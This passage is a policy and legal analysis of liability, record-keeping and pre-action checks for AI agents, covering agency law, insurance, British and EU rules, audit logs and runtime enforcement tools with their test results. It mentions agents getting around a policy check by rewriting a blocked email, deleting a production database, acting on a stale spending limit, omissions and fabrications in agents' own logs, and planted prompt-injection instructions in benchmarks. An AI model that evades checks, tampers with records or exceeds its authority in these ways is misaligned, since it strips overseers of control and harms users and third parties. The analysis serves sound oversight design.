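Legislators can also restrict the contracts an agent may make. A ceiling of $500 per contract would rule out the Chicago booking. It should apply to the whole price, because a ceiling on the nightly rate would allow a month's stay at $400 a night. A list of excluded contracts, like the one Hacker and Holweg proposed for sales of a company's core assets, would not rule out the Chicago booking, because nobody would list hotel rooms when booking them is one of the main reasons to have an agent.

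A cooling-off period lets the user cancel after the agent has signed. Consumers in Britain and the EU already have 14 days to cancel many online purchases, but not accommodation for specific dates, since a hotel may be unable to resell a room that a guest cancels late. A shorter period would be fairer to sellers. American air-travel rules offer a model, requiring airlines to let passengers hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours if they book at least a week before departure. A similar rule for agents would have saved the traveller $1,200 if the traveller had read the confirmation that day.

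Requiring a human signature would prevent the mistake more reliably, because the traveller would see the price before owing anything. It would also remove much of the convenience of using an agent, so it makes most sense for contracts that people sign rarely, such as a mortgage or a lease.

A drafter also has to say what happens to a contract that breaks the limit. If the contract is void, the hotel bears the loss, although it may not have known its customer was software. If the contract remains valid and the provider pays a fine, the traveller still owes $1,200. Letting the user choose whether to keep the contract protects the user best, but it also lets the user speculate. A user whose agent bought $50,000 of copper without the required signature could wait a month, then keep the copper if the price rose or cancel if it fell. The right to cancel should therefore expire quickly and apply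 only where the seller knew, or could have checked, that it was dealing with an agent.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 limits American states' freedom to void contracts made by AI agents. Under the Act, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. A state law that voided every contract over $500 made by an agent would probably conflict with the Act. A law that fined the agent's provider but left the contract in force would be less likely to conflict.

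### What agency law offers

Agency law, which Desai and Riedl used to look for technical controls, also determines when a principal is bound by what an agent did. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to analyse AI agents. Kolt gives the example of a user who gives an agent $100,000 and asks it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it must report back, whether it may hire other agents, and who is liable if something goes wrong. Kolt groups these difficulties under information asymmetry (the agent has information that its user lacks), authority, loyalty and delegation.

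Agency law is useful for analysing the Chicago hotel booking. A human assistant who knew the traveller's habits could not reasonably have believed that "a good hotel" meant $600 a night, so the assistant would have lacked actual authority. The traveller might still owe the hotel under the doctrine of apparent authority, which applies when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to believe that the agent has permission. Handing over a card and a hotel login might be enough. If the traveller learned the price and stayed anyway, that would ratify the booking. These doctrines depend on what each side did and could reasonably believe, so courts can apply them to software by analogy.

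The analogy between an AI agent and a human assistant fails when someone has to pay compensation. A human assistant who exceeds the employer's instructions may have to compensate the employer, or the outsider if the employer owes nothing. Software cannot, because it has no money and is not a legal person. The standard American definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires one person to consent to act for another and under that other's control, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. A claimant has to look for a company behind it.

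Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. A bonus or a threat of dismissal does not motivate software, and people cannot easily supervise software when they cannot interpret its decisions and it makes them at a speed and scale no employee could match. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activity visible and to assign liability for it.

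The companies that supply agents still respond to incentives, which is both encouraging and worrying. If the company behind the travel agent earned a 15% commission, it would make $180 on the $1,200 booking but only $60 on a $400 one. Agency law would require a human travel agent to disclose or avoid such a conflict of interest. The same duty would make sense for the company, and Senator Warner's draft contains a similar one.

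### Judging conduct without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argued in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that laws based on intent could leave people harmed by AI systems without a remedy, because current systems do not have intentions as people do. Under American defamation law, for example, a politician who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents the statement, there may be nobody who had the required state of mind.

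Ayres and Balkin propose using objective standards, which compare conduct with what the law expects instead of asking what anyone was thinking. Courts already judge people this way. A driver whose carelessness causes a crash is liable even after trying hard to be careful, and a contract means what a reasonable reader would take it to mean. Ayres and Balkin would apply similar standards to AI programs and hold responsible the people and companies that design, deploy and use those programs. A business should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

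For the Chicago booking, a court would ask what a reasonably careful travel agent would have done with the instruction. Such an agent would probably check the budget before making a non-refundable booking at three times the traveller's usual price. The company's intentions and what happened inside the model would be irrelevant.

This is persuasive for ordinary mistakes, but the standard is hard to set. An agent can compare 500 hotels in a few seconds, which no human travel agent would attempt, so a human standard may be too low. The same agent may miss something a child would notice. Errors are also harder to judge when software makes them in bulk. Suppose an agent makes a million bookings and gets 99.9% of them right. That is probably better than most people would do, but 1,000 travellers would still have the wrong booking. A court might find carelessness 1,000 times if it looked at each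 booking separately, but none if it looked at how the company designed and tested the agent. Ayres and Balkin's principle suggests that courts should look at each booking where a person would have been liable for the same mistake. Claimants would then not need to understand the model.

California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, stops developers and users of AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Forkast's *What is agent compliance*. The law does not create a new duty, and a claimant still has to prove that the defendant did something wrong or that some other law imposes liability without fault.

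### Who takes care and who can pay

Negligence makes people pay for harm they could have prevented with reasonable care, while strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful. Compulsory insurance can accompany either rule and ensures that money is available. The table shows who would bear the extra $800 in Chicago if a statute applied each rule to the company that provides the agent. A statute would be necessary because courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss outside a contract.

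| Rule for the provider | Who bears the extra $800 | Who has a reason to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | The traveller | The traveller, who will state a budget next time |
| Negligence | The provider, if a careful provider would have made the agent confirm the price; otherwise the traveller | Both |
| Strict liability | The provider | Mainly the provider |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The provider's insurer | The provider, if its premium depends on its precautions |

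The provider could argue for paying less than $800 under any of these rules, because the traveller got a better room. Strict liability also needs an exception for careless users. Otherwise a traveller could ask for "a good hotel", stay in the suite and make the provider pay for it. A court could reduce the award when the instruction was vague, but then it would again have to judge whether someone had been careful enough, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

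A different weakness of negligence is that a provider that has taken adequate precautions has no reason to limit how widely people use its agent, even if the agent's remaining mistakes do more harm than its use is worth. Strict liability gives the provider a reason by making it pay for that harm.

Some defendants cannot pay for larger harms. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Suppose a small firm with $3 million in assets runs an agent that maintains other companies' databases. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will destroy data worth $10 million. A safety check would cost $20,000 a year and halve that chance. The check is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by $50,000 a year.

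A firm that could pay the full $10 million would buy the check under strict liability, because its expected yearly cost would fall from $100,000 to $70,000. The calculation is different for the small firm, which can lose only $3 million. The figures below assume that the firm cares only about money, that courts would treat the check as reasonable care, and that insurers charge exactly the expected loss.

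| Rule for the small firm | Yearly cost without the check | Yearly cost with the check | Does it buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $30,000 | $35,000 | No |
| Negligence | $30,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, with insurance priced according to precautions | $100,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, with insurance at one price for everyone | $100,000 | $120,000 | No |

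Negligence works better than strict liability here because buying the check frees the firm from all liability. But if the firm had only $1 million, its expected cost without the check would be $10,000, so it would not spend $20,000 on the check under either rule. Negligence also leaves customers with nothing if the firm buys the check and the data is lost anyway. Compulsory insurance would pay them, and it would also encourage the firm to buy the check, as long as the insurer could tell whether it had done so.

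Strict liability for harms caused by agents, with insurance priced according to precautions, looks best where the possible loss is large and the deployer is small. This approach depends heavily on insurers having enough experience of agents to know which precautions work. Negligence is probably adequate for a hotel booking, where the provider can afford the loss and the traveller can help prevent it.

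### What British regulators expect

Britain has no statute on liability for AI agents, but its regulators have said repeatedly that existing duties apply in full. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commission, the data protection regulator still usually called the ICO, turned its attention to agents after getting ten AI developers to change how they handle personal data. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

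The ICO has not yet decided who is barred from using that excuse. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. If an agent decides by itself to send a customer's address to a delivery firm, the controller might be the business that deployed the agent, the company that supplied it, or both. The ICO asked for evidence on this question, security and logging by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) says the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

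On 30 October the four regulators that work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement on personal AI agents. They are the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents and announces no new liability rule. An earlier DRCF paper on the future of agents was blunter about autonomy. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, no British regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, because an organisation's legal responsibility stays the same however autonomous its agent is. The four regulators' letter to ministers of 16 November (DRCF, 2026) sets out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

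The most detailed advice is in the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026). It tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies it. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop has broken the law. The CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may force it to compensate customers. The guidance also advises businesses to test agents before using them and to have people check their decisions regularly.

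The comparison with employees works well for a shop, which chose the agent and profits from it. It works less well for the Chicago traveller. But the traveller also deployed an agent, so if autonomy never reduces a deployer's responsibility, the traveller can no more use it as an excuse than the shop can. The regulators are mostly concerned with companies. When Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to personal agents, so Meta must describe Muse clearly and offer fair terms. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from the same week, addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

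A British traveller may have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that contracts to provide a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it cannot exclude that duty in its terms. This is in effect a negligence rule, so the traveller could argue that a careful service would have asked about the price. The claim is less certain if the traveller pays nothing for the agent.

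In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, that covers AI agents acting on people's behalf. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still expects users to do too much to protect themselves. A rule that held users to every booking their agents made and gave them no claim against the provider would deserve the same criticism.

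### Liability without limits

Liability has advantages over limits set in advance. A legislator who caps hotel bookings at $500 has to guess what every traveller needs, while a provider that must pay for bad bookings can decide when its agent should ask the user first. Liability also covers harms that legislators did not list in advance. Perault prefers enforcing existing law for similar reasons, which are sound when the company is easy to find and able to pay.

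It is weaker when the harm is small. Few people would sue over $800, and nobody would sue over Fowler's $31.43 of eggs, so a provider could make thousands of such mistakes without going to court. Fines and compensation orders of the kind the CMA can seek would help, because a regulator can add the losses together.

Liability also fails when the harm exceeds the defendant's assets, as the database example shows, and insurers will not sell unlimited cover. Even a defendant that can pay may not take enough care. Knight Capital bore its entire trading loss of more than $460 million, yet it had not connected its position limit to its order router. Liability to others could hardly have given it a stronger reason to do so. An automatic limit would have worked whether or not Knight's managers had thought about the risk.

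Money is also a poor remedy for some losses. A court can award damages for a leaked medical record but cannot make the record secret again.

Sometimes nobody can find the deployer. Victims of hit-and-run accidents in Britain face a similar problem, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, compensates them. A levy on registered agent providers could compensate people harmed by unidentified agents. It would not deter the people responsible, since honest providers would be paying for dishonest ones, so deterrence would have to come from registration and access limits.

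The last difficulty is that several firms may share the blame. One company trains the model, a second builds an agent on it, and a third deploys the agent. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". Each firm can plausibly say that another should have prevented the harm. A policy brief from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, mentions an agent that deleted a company's entire production database. No existing case law settles which firm is responsible for such harm, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

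The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of fault. However, it compensates only for injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The owner of the deleted database would therefore have no claim under it, and neither would the traveller, whose loss is purely financial.

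Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated car that causes an accident while driving itself to pay the victim first, so the victim does not have to find out whether the sensors, the software or the owner caused the crash. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. A statute on AI agents could similarly make the deployer's insurer pay first and then claim against the agent's supplier or the model's developer, whom some pending American bills would also make liable.

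Such a scheme would work better alongside limits set in advance than instead of them. If an agent cannot spend more than $1,000 a day or delete a database without approval, an insurer can estimate the worst likely loss and set a premium, but it has little basis for setting one if the agent can do anything its user can. The insurer would also need proof of which company's mistake caused a loss before it could recover any money, and perhaps only the deployer would have access to that evidence.

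## Keeping records of what agents do

An insurer needs proof to recover its money from the company at fault, and much of that proof has to come from the action log, a record of what an agent did, when, and under whose authority. Existing logs are often not detailed enough for this. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* that the logs commonly leave out retries, approvals and handovers between agents, and that few are protected against later changes.

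### What an entry has to contain

For each action, a usable log records the agent and its principal, the authority the agent relied on, the proposed action and its inputs, the result, any approval, and any handover to another agent. One missing item can make the rest useless. If a log shows that an agent queried a customer database but omits the query and the answer, an investigator can't tell from it whose details the agent retrieved. Similarly, if the law requires approval for large payments and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether any payment broke the law.

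The order of events matters too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent corrected a problem or got around the check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues for this reason that logs must preserve the sequence of linked steps. The format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does so by recording a number for each task, the number of the task that called it, and a number for the whole job.

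The record of an approval should include the summary the approver saw, along with their name and the time. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that technical logs miss failures in how people delegate work to AI and oversee it. A log may show that a manager clicked "approve" without showing what was on the manager's screen.

### A purchase that went wrong

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The sample log below adds a second agent and some invented figures. Any order over the limit needs the IT manager's approval.

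| Step | Time | Who acted | Authority relied on | Proposed action and inputs | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:02 | buyer-7, for the IT manager | Manager's request | Look up the spending limit | Not needed | Limit A: $20,000 |
| 2 | Mon 09:05 | buyer-7 | Limit A | Hand the negotiation and limit A to negotiator-3 | Not needed | Accepted |
| 3 | Tue 14:10 | IT manager | Own authority | Replace limit A with limit B: $10,000 | Not needed | Saved |
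| 4 | Wed 11:30 | negotiator-3, for buyer-7 | Limit A | Order 8 servers at $2,300 each, $18,400 in total | None sought | Seller accepted |
| 5 | Wed 11:31 | buyer-7 | Limit A | Pay the seller $18,400 | None sought | Payment system refused: over limit B |

The purchase failed at step 5, but the payment system correctly applied limit B. The mistake came a minute earlier, when negotiator-3 placed the order under a limit that the manager had replaced about 21 hours before. It sought no approval because $18,400 was within limit A, which it had received from buyer-7 at the handover. The log has no entry of either agent looking up the limit again after Monday. The fault therefore lies in the agents' setup, which should make them check the limit immediately before ordering. With a log of only times, actions and results, an investigator would have seen an accepted order and a refused payment, and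 might have blamed the payment system.

Even with the log, the company and whoever supplied its agents could still argue over who designed them to check only once. The log also has no entry for a message telling the agents about limit B, so either the company sent none or the log failed to record it. Nian and colleagues regard this ambiguity as an open problem. A rule could reduce it by requiring an entry whenever someone changes an agent's authority, listing which running agents received the news, even if none did.

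### Who holds the log

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a mistake in it. A hash chain is a common protection. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changed the order in step 4 from $18,400 to $9,400, the fingerprint of that entry would no longer match the one stored in step 5. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company also has to regularly deposit the latest one with an outsider. If the entries are also digitally signed, an outsider can check them without relying on the system that produced them.

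These methods protect only the entries that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it flagged none of them, but a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising, because an unrecorded action leaves no gap in the chain. The AI AGENT Act would still have agents keep records of their own actions.

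A law should therefore require a second record from someone the agent does not control, such as a bank or the owner of the system the agent enters. Even that record is complete only if the agent cannot act another way. A payment gateway's log would miss an order placed through a browser with a saved card, like the one Operator placed. The agent should also have no permission to alter either record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker who took over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence, and that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. These measures should add little delay, since Nian and colleagues found that checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

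Logs should also distinguish between running copies of an agent, as Reid and colleagues recommend. If the company ran five negotiators under one name, the logs would appear to show a single agent contradicting itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also recommends regular snapshots of each agent's tools, memory and rules. Without them, an investigator cannot tell a lasting change in an agent's behaviour from ordinary variation between runs.

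### Two companies, two logs

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote a framework for Australia's industry department on agents that work across organisations. It classes execution-chain logging, which records every agent's actions, messages, handovers and intermediate results, as a "foundational" control, meaning that other controls depend on it. Keeping such a record within one company mostly requires better bookkeeping, but when agents from different companies work together, each company can record only what its own agents do.

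The server seller, for example, would have its own log, which might show that an agent called sales-2 accepted order 88-401 at 11:28 by the seller's clock. That log would not include negotiator-3 or limit A, and sales-2 is missing from the buyer's log. An investigator could match one order by its price, but probably not 10,000 orders a day that pass through several resellers. The two agents may also have interpreted the deal differently, so that one recorded a firm order and the other a provisional quote. Either company may refuse to show its log to the other.

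The framework proposes a shared identity system, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each company on its own part of the record. A signature commits the company to one version of events but does not prove that an action happened. Companies could put these records on a public ledger that neither side controls, though *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a ledger does not solve the problem of matching one company's records to the other's. A less demanding rule would require both agents to record the same transaction number and exchange signed receipts.

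Someone also has to be responsible for making the records fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. That suits an online marketplace, but a direct deal between two companies' agents may have no such operator. Reid and colleagues add that nobody may have the authority to issue identities on the open internet, and many agents will therefore have no identity that others can verify.

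Even a complete joint record may not identify a culprit. In another of the framework's examples, several retailers' pricing agents separately learn that undercutting one another is unprofitable, and customers end up paying more. Each agent's log would contain reasonable decisions, because the harm came from the combination of those decisions across agents.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs only for high-risk systems. *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It has no such list for an agent that screens job applicants, so what that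 agent records will depend largely on a technical standard for logging that was still a draft in April 2026.

Under the AI Act, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to deployers, who must also monitor the system (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*). Both periods apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. Providers must also give authorities access to their logs in response to a reasoned request under Article 21(2) (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*).

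The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the logging and retention duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. It also gives the EU's AI Office five years to fine companies under its supervision, which generally include those that build an agent on their own model. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but a company that kept its logs for only six months might already have deleted the evidence.

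Many general agents will fall outside these duties because they have no high-risk purpose. For a personal assistant that answers email and books travel, *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists only the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act, even if the assistant uses the same model as an agent that ranks job applicants. The agents that bought the servers would probably not be high-risk either. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would extend these duties to additional general agents, but only where providers have not properly excluded high-risk uses.

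Two exemptions narrow the duties further. Article 2(10), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties. Article 111(2) exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their designs later change significantly. Providers often replace the models behind their agents, so whether an agent keeps this exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

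Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, a podcast from the law firm Reed Smith, say that regulators apply existing record-keeping rules to American financial firms' use of AI but give little guidance on which outputs count as records. A chatbot's conversation with a customer is fairly clearly a record. The internal work of chatbots and agents is harder to classify, and some firms keep more records of it than they may need because they do not know how regulators will react.

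### The privacy objection

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log is a valuable target because it may contain the whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, the personal data the agent retrieved and details of its credentials. If an agent sorts a doctor's email, a full log of its inputs includes a second copy of the patients' messages. The evidence on omissions suggests giving the log to an outsider, but then one more company holds those messages.

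*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping records with enough detail for an audit but no more personal data than necessary. An entry could contain an email's sender, its recipient and a fingerprint (hash) of the text. If someone later produced the email, the fingerprint would prove that it was the one the agent had read. The company could also delete the email without breaking the hash chain. However, if nobody kept a copy, the text could not be recovered from the fingerprint. Fingerprints also protect short items such as dates of birth poorly, because anyone who has the fingerprint can test every possible date against it.

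The law can also set different retention periods for different parts of the log. A company might keep full inputs for 30 days and basic entries for a year, but stop deleting anything relevant once someone reports an incident. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Spanish data protection authority's February 2026 guidance on agents' memory similarly calls for strict retention periods, and for separating one user's data from another's.

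*When Agents Act Unwatched* also proposes limiting access, so that a person affected by an agent would see only the action that concerned them, the reason given for it, the provider responsible and the remedy available. A stricter rule would keep the whole log sealed until an incident. That would protect privacy well, but nobody could use the log to discover an incident, so a data leak might go unnoticed for years. A reasonable compromise is to let software scan amounts, recipients and limits continuously, but require a reported incident or a court order before people can open the contents. Users would still lose some privacy, since even a list of the clinics an agent has contacted reveals a lot about its user.

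### Reading the log in time

A log shows what happened, but it can't stop anything unless someone reads it in time. The seller had already accepted the order by the time the log showed that negotiator-3 had relied on the wrong limit. Even when there is time, people don't reliably read records or respond to them. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on the warning emails.

Reid and colleagues describe how people who review busy agents come to trust automated results too readily and, after enough requests, approve requests by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. A regulator could ask companies for that rate. If a company's reviewers caught only three of 20 planted errors, its log would be useful mainly for assigning blame afterwards.

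Reading the records later limits harm that builds up slowly, such as an agent overpaying a supplier by $40 on every order. It comes too late to prevent a single irreversible act, such as erasing a database with no backup, so software has to check such acts before they take effect.

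## Checking actions before they take effect

Software can stop an agent's action only if the request passes through an enforcement point before taking effect. Banks and calendar services check the requests that reach them. A company that deploys an agent can also put its own check between the agent and all its tools. In published tests, such checks stop most of the forbidden actions they can recognise, but they also stop some harmless ones. Because forbidden actions are rare, even a very low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers.

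### One email, from request to verdict

Suppose the agent that read the takeover file now proposes to email its summary to the supplier. The email is still only a request that specifies a tool, an address and the text to send. The host, an ordinary program that runs the agent and connects it to its tools, intercepts the request before it reaches the email program. The host has the request checked against the company's rules, then allows it, refuses it, delays it or refers it to a person.

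On 2 June, Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) introduced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open-source standard for this step that works with agents from any company. The announcement listed five checkpoints. The current documentation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, lists eight and states that details may still change. The checkpoints are at the start and end of a session, at the user's input, at the final output, and before and after each call to the model or to a tool. The checkpoint before a tool call matters most for a rule on actions.

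At that checkpoint the host sends ACS a snapshot, which describes the proposed call and anything else the rule needs, such as the user's role, the agent's earlier calls and any approval. ACS applies the deployer's rule and returns one of five verdicts:

- *Allow* lets the call proceed.
- *Warn* also lets it proceed, but records or displays a warning.
- *Deny* tells the host to block it.
- *Escalate* sends it for approval, and the host must block it if no approver is available.
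- *Transform* replaces it with an altered version, for example one without an account number.

None of these is a timed delay, so a deployer that wants large payments to wait for a day has to build that separately.

In Microsoft's worked example, an agent may email only colleagues. A rule checks the recipient's address and denies the call if it is outside the company, which would stop the email to the supplier. ACS can also apply a path rule, but it stores nothing between calls, so the host has to record what the agent has read and include that record in every snapshot. If the host leaves the takeover file out of the record, ACS treats the message as an ordinary email.

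Two features of ACS would be worth copying into a legal rule. If the rule or the software fails, the verdict is "deny", and identical inputs produce identical verdicts, as Kaptein and colleagues require of path rules. But according to the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, ACS only issues the verdict, and the host has to carry it out. A law that only required companies to install such software would therefore repeat Knight Capital's mistake of having a limit that did not stop the orders. The law should require companies to ensure that no covered call reaches a tool without a verdict that permits it.

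### Who runs the check

The deployer is one of several parties that could check an action, and each sees a different part of it.

| Who checks | What it can see | What it usually cannot see | Whose interests it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the full tool call | What happens inside other companies' systems | Its own |
| Receiving platform | The request, the account and the platform's own records | The user's instructions and what the agent did elsewhere | Its own, including any interest in keeping out competitors |
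| Bank | The amount, the payee and the account's history | What the user wanted to buy, unless a mandate describes it | Its own and the account holder's |
| Cloud provider | Which programs connect to which services | The content of encrypted messages and the reason for them | Its customer's, who is usually the deployer |

Only the deployer's check can connect the email to the takeover file, but the deployer has the least reason to stop an action that earns it money and harms a stranger. Its check also covers only the agents it has connected to that check. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* describes software that turns an ACS policy into firewall rules for a cloud network, so an agent that ignores its policy still cannot reach a forbidden service. Aviatrix sells the firewall, but its argument for a check outside the agent is sound. However, the firewall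 cannot tell a harmless email from a harmful one if both go through a permitted email service.

A bank's check on an agent's actions may protect the bank from its customer as well as from the agent. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a draft from a banking industry body, calls for controls that can block any instruction without verifiable authority and refuse "a dangerous human mandate", though a customer may disagree with the bank about what is dangerous.

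A law should assign each check to a party that has the necessary information and, where possible, no interest in allowing the action. A bank is well placed to enforce a spending cap. The deployer has to enforce rules on confidential files, so an outside record of its decisions is more important there.

### What the tests found

The first of these systems to be widely compared with others check one tool call at a time. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The attempted transfer triggers the rule, and the user must confirm it if the recipient is not a verified family member. The agent would therefore need confirmation to pay a new colleague called Bob, but not to pay the user's son of the same name.

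*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes listing the tools an agent may use for a task and the values it may enter into them. An AI model writes the list from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each revision would widen the agent's permissions, and any that would needs approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

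Two systems from 2026 take account of earlier steps. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks each call against the record of everything the agent has done in the task. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system. It detects which files the command reads and where it would send data, and makes the changes real only if the rules allow them.

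| System | Tasks and agents | Forbidden actions stopped | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs code | Over 90% of unsafe code runs | Not measured |
| AgentSpec | Household tasks for an agent that controls a robot arm | All hazardous tasks | Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Progent | Office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, for an agent using GPT-4o | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little or none |
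| VIGIL | 152 recorded runs of office, operations and engineering tasks, some by Claude Code | 69 of 72 runs that broke a rule | 8 of 80 harmless runs flagged |
| Tether | 1,934 recorded runs by coding agents | 344 of 344 attacks | 74 of 1,590 harmless runs blocked |

The high success rates partly reflect the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues retested the two older systems on rules that span several steps, such as a requirement to validate a file before using it. AgentSpec caught 34 of the 72 violations and Progent caught 40. Progent also flagged 47 of the 80 harmless runs, because its lists rarely included every safe command. An AI model that judged each whole run caught 48 violations and flagged five harmless runs. These tasks suited VIGIL. On a benchmark where a single call usually reveals the violation, all four methods caught at least 95% of violations. The retest still supports writing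 rules on execution paths when the harm depends on earlier steps.

Tether's perfect score likewise covers only runs that its software could follow. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required judging content, which Tether does not do. Some of its false alarms are also debatable, since 50 of the 74 involved unrequested changes to protected files.

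Researchers disagree about how these checks affect the number of tasks agents complete. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) added simple software checks to agents for customer service, cars and medicine. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because they tried a permitted alternative when a check blocked an action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports higher task success. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that checks made no significant difference on one of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used.

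*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which checks eliminated violations, but the share of deliveries completed fell to 85%. In the paper's smaller test with a language model, the checks refused more calls in harmless runs than in attacked ones. Tiffany and colleagues found that Sapien, which writes a new rule for each task, caused at most two extra failures in 20 tasks. Sapien often blocked useful work because the model writing the rule could not see the data and guessed wrongly about it. Checks probably interfere least with agents that have narrow jobs, because the people who write the rules know what the work involves.

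Live use may also differ from these tests. The tests of VIGIL and Tether mostly replayed recorded runs, but a real agent that meets a refusal will try something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows mathematically that results from runs without a check may not predict how well the check works once it changes the agent's behaviour. Conditions can also change after a check has approved an action. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated robot trials in which checks intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but when conditions changed during a task, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases. A regulator should therefore ask for results from live agents, including the number of tasks they failed to finish.

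### A thousand alarms for ten violations

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 10 are forbidden. A check flags 99% of the forbidden actions and 0.1% of the others. A person spends five minutes reviewing each flagged action.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- All alarms: about 1,010, of which roughly one in 100 is real
- Review time: 1,010 × 5 minutes ≈ 84 hours

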